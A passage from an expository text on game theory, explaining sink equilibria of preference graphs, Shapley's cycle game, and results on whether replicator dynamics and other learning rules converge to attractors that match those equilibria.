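Starting from Top and Centre, player 2 gains by moving to Right. Player 1 then gains by moving to Middle, player 2 by moving to Left, player 1 by moving to Bottom, player 2 by moving to Centre, and player 1 by returning to Top. Each move raises the mover's payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers the other player's from 2 to 1. Neither player gains by moving from this cycle of six profiles to any of the three on the diagonal, where both get 0. From each diagonal profile, either player gains by moving. The cycle is therefore the game's only sink equilibrium.

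The game's only Nash equilibrium is mixed, with each player choosing each strategy a third of the time. Each player then earns 1 on average, and a diagonal profile occurs a third of the time. On the cycle, the two payoffs add up to 3. Thus, although the sink equilibrium is a set of profiles and not a single point, it excludes outcomes that the Nash equilibrium allows. Biggar and Shames prove that Shapley's graph is the smallest two-player graph with neither a pure equilibrium nor a cycle of four profiles.

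Sink equilibria can also be too inclusive. Biggar and Shames give a two-by-three game in which every profile is reachable from every other, so the only sink equilibrium contains every profile, even though one of player 2's strategies is dominated.

Every sink equilibrium H of a graph with missing arrows is also a sink equilibrium of some graph that fills the gaps, a result that partly resembles Bade's theorem on Nash equilibria. To construct the filled graph, we rank profiles inside H above those outside it whenever a player can choose between them, then fill the remaining gaps in any consistent way. This contradicts no existing arrow, since none leaves H. However, a sink equilibrium of a filled graph may not be a sink equilibrium of the original. If we restore the missing arrow in matching pennies, all four profiles together form a sink equilibrium, whereas only TH forms one when the arrow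 is missing. Every sink equilibrium of a filled graph does contain at least one from the original, because a set that no arrow leaves after the filling had no arrow leaving it before. The filled graph is always the preference graph of some game with complete preferences, but those preferences may not be a completion of the players' own, since the players' rankings of profiles that no arrow connects could conflict with the filled graph.

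### Players who learn

Shapley devised the game to show that learning need not lead to a Nash equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the others' average past behaviour. In Shapley's game, play goes round the six-profile cycle ever more slowly, and the averages never converge. Shapley stated the result for every game with the same ordering of strategies, so it depends only on the graph.

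Recent work mostly concerns the replicator dynamic, which comes from evolutionary biology and is also the continuous version of a widely used learning algorithm, multiplicative weights. Each player raises the probability of strategies that do better than her current average and lowers that of the rest. If x is the probability of a strategy, U its expected payoff and Ū the player's average payoff, then

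dx/dt = x(U − Ū).

An attracting set is a set of mixed profiles to which every trajectory that starts close enough converges, and an attractor is a smallest such set. In 2019 Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras suggested that sink equilibria are good approximations of attractors. This would be very convenient, since one can compute sink equilibria in time proportional to the size of the graph, while the replicator dynamic can be chaotic. Biggar and Shames then proved that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, so that a game has only finitely many attractors. They put the rest of the suggestion as two conjectures:

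- Each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium, and each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor.
- More precisely, each attractor is the content of a sink equilibrium, which consists of the mixed profiles that can produce only pure profiles belonging to it.

*The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (Biggar and Shames, 2023) proves the conjectures for two-player zero-sum games. Such a game has only one sink equilibrium, and the content of that equilibrium is the only attractor. In one three-by-three example, the sink equilibrium contains every profile except the one in which both players choose their first strategy. The attractor consists of all mixed profiles in which at least one player never uses their first strategy. Two zero-sum games with the same preference graph have the same attractor, even if their payoffs differ.

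A two-player zero-sum game has only one sink equilibrium because two separate ones would require its preference graph to contain the graph of a coordination game, which is impossible. Reversing one player's arrows in a zero-sum game gives a graph that also fits a game in which both players want the same thing, and such a graph has no cycles. But reversing one player's arrows in the coordination graph gives the graph of matching pennies, which is a cycle.

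### Why the conjectures fail

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved both conjectures. The core of their three-player counterexample is a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and each receives 1 if the sum of the choices is odd and 0 if it is even.

At 000, every player wants to switch to 1. Once one of them does, the sum is odd and nobody wants to move. The arrows therefore lead from 000 to 100, 010 and 001 and stop there. No path from 000 leads to 111, which is also an equilibrium.

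Now let the players shift gradually and together. Player 1 gains 1 by choosing 1 instead of 0 if the other two make the same choice, and loses 1 if they differ. If all three choose 1 with the same probability w, the replicator dynamic becomes

dw/dt = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)².

The right-hand side is never negative. From just above 0, w rises towards 1/2, and from just above 1/2, it rises towards 1. An attracting set that contains 000 must therefore contain the midpoint, where everyone chooses at random, and so must also contain 111. Biggar and Papadimitriou embed this game in a larger one, in which two players have a third strategy. In the larger game, 000 and 111 belong to different sink equilibria, and any attractor that contains the first must contain the second.

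Each arrow describes one player moving while the others stand still, but here all three move at once. Biggar and Papadimitriou call the profile 000 a local source. It belongs to a sink equilibrium, but in some part of the game that extends outside that equilibrium, every player gains by switching to any other strategy. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the content of a sink equilibrium with a local source is never an attractor. Whether every failure involves a local source is still open.

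Two-player games needed a different construction, because in these games every profile that both players want to leave has a path to every pure equilibrium. One player moves to her equilibrium strategy, which she prefers to her current one, and then the other does the same. Biggar and Papadimitriou link several two-by-two parts so that trajectories pass from one mixed equilibrium to the next, and eventually from one sink equilibrium to another. The resulting game has two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

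Their counterexamples do not rule out some important cases. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that any sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the payoffs. This covers Shapley's game and a three-player game by James Jordan in which each player wants to choose differently from the player on their left. Both games have a six-profile cycle. Earlier proofs for Jordan's game relied on particular payoffs.

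Learning does not always end in a sink equilibrium. *Preference graphs* describes a nine-by-nine game, due to Dean Foster and Peyton Young, in which a path of improvements leads from every profile to a pure equilibrium. Yet from some starting points, fictitious play cycles through the same 18 profiles forever, even though arrows lead out of the cycle.

### When preferences are enough

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, study follow-the-regularized-leader, a broader family of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamic. Each player keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned and favours those with high totals, with a penalty that keeps her from committing too abruptly. Players who learn this way have no regret in the long run, which means that the amount by which their average payoff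 falls short of the best fixed strategy's shrinks to zero.

A set of mixed profiles is stable here if players who start near it stay near it and converge to it. Abbadi and colleagues prove that no player can strictly gain by moving from a pure profile in a stable set to one outside it. The graph can thus rule out predictions for the whole family of rules, and it can also confirm some. If each player is restricted to some of her strategies and no arrow leaves the resulting set of profiles, the set of all mixtures of those strategies is stable. A single profile is a special case, so every strict pure equilibrium is stable.

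For the versions of these rules that never abandon a strategy completely, the result shows that the smallest attractors are exactly the pure equilibria in games without ties where improvements can always lead to a pure equilibrium. Such games are common when many players have few strategies each. Abbadi and colleagues cite a result that, among random games with a pure equilibrium, the share where improvements cannot always lead to one shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows.

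Preferences alone are not enough to tell whether play will stay near a set of profiles unless the set contains every combination of the strategies that appear in it. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three players and two strategies each, whose profiles are the corners of a cube. No arrow leaves one set of seven corners, but near the centre of the cube's top face, where two players are mixing, the third gains on average by moving down. Under every learning rule in the family, she does so before the others have moved towards another part of the set, and play drifts into the interior of the cube.

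To restore stability, they add a condition on payoffs. For a profile β inside the set and a profile α outside it, add up what each player would gain at β by switching alone to her part of α:

Φ(β, α) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)].

If no arrow leaves the set and this sum is never positive, the set's content is stable under the replicator dynamic. This is because the probability of an outside profile α changes at a rate equal to that probability times the players' total gain from moving towards α. Near the set, almost all play is inside it, so the outside profiles become less likely.

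In Shapley's game, take β to be Middle and Right, and α to be Top and Left. Player 1 would lose 1 by switching to Top and player 2 would gain 1 by switching to Left, so the sum is 0. The sum is never positive for the other pairs, so the condition holds and the cycle is stable. But the condition adds different players' gains, so it depends on the units of their payoffs. If we multiply player 2's payoffs by ten, the same sum becomes 9 and the condition fails. The graph has not changed, so by the theorem on cycles the six profiles still form an attractor. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, as Abbadi and colleagues show with a different example.

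Knowing a game's attractors can leave much of its behaviour undetermined. Abbadi and colleagues plot four games that have the same graph and differ in only one payoff. None has an attractor smaller than the whole space of mixed profiles, but play ends up in a different region in each game.

All these learning rules use numerical payoffs, so they do not apply directly to players with gaps. The result about restricted strategies still holds for every choice of utilities that respects the players' strict preferences, provided that every move out of the set is strictly worse for the player who could make it. It is not enough that no arrow leaves the set. In matching pennies with a gap between HH and TH, for example, no arrow leaves TH, and player 1's preferences allow utilities that rank either profile higher. TH is stable if player 1 learns from utilities that rank it above HH, but if they rank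 HH higher, the four-profile cycle returns and TH is not stable.
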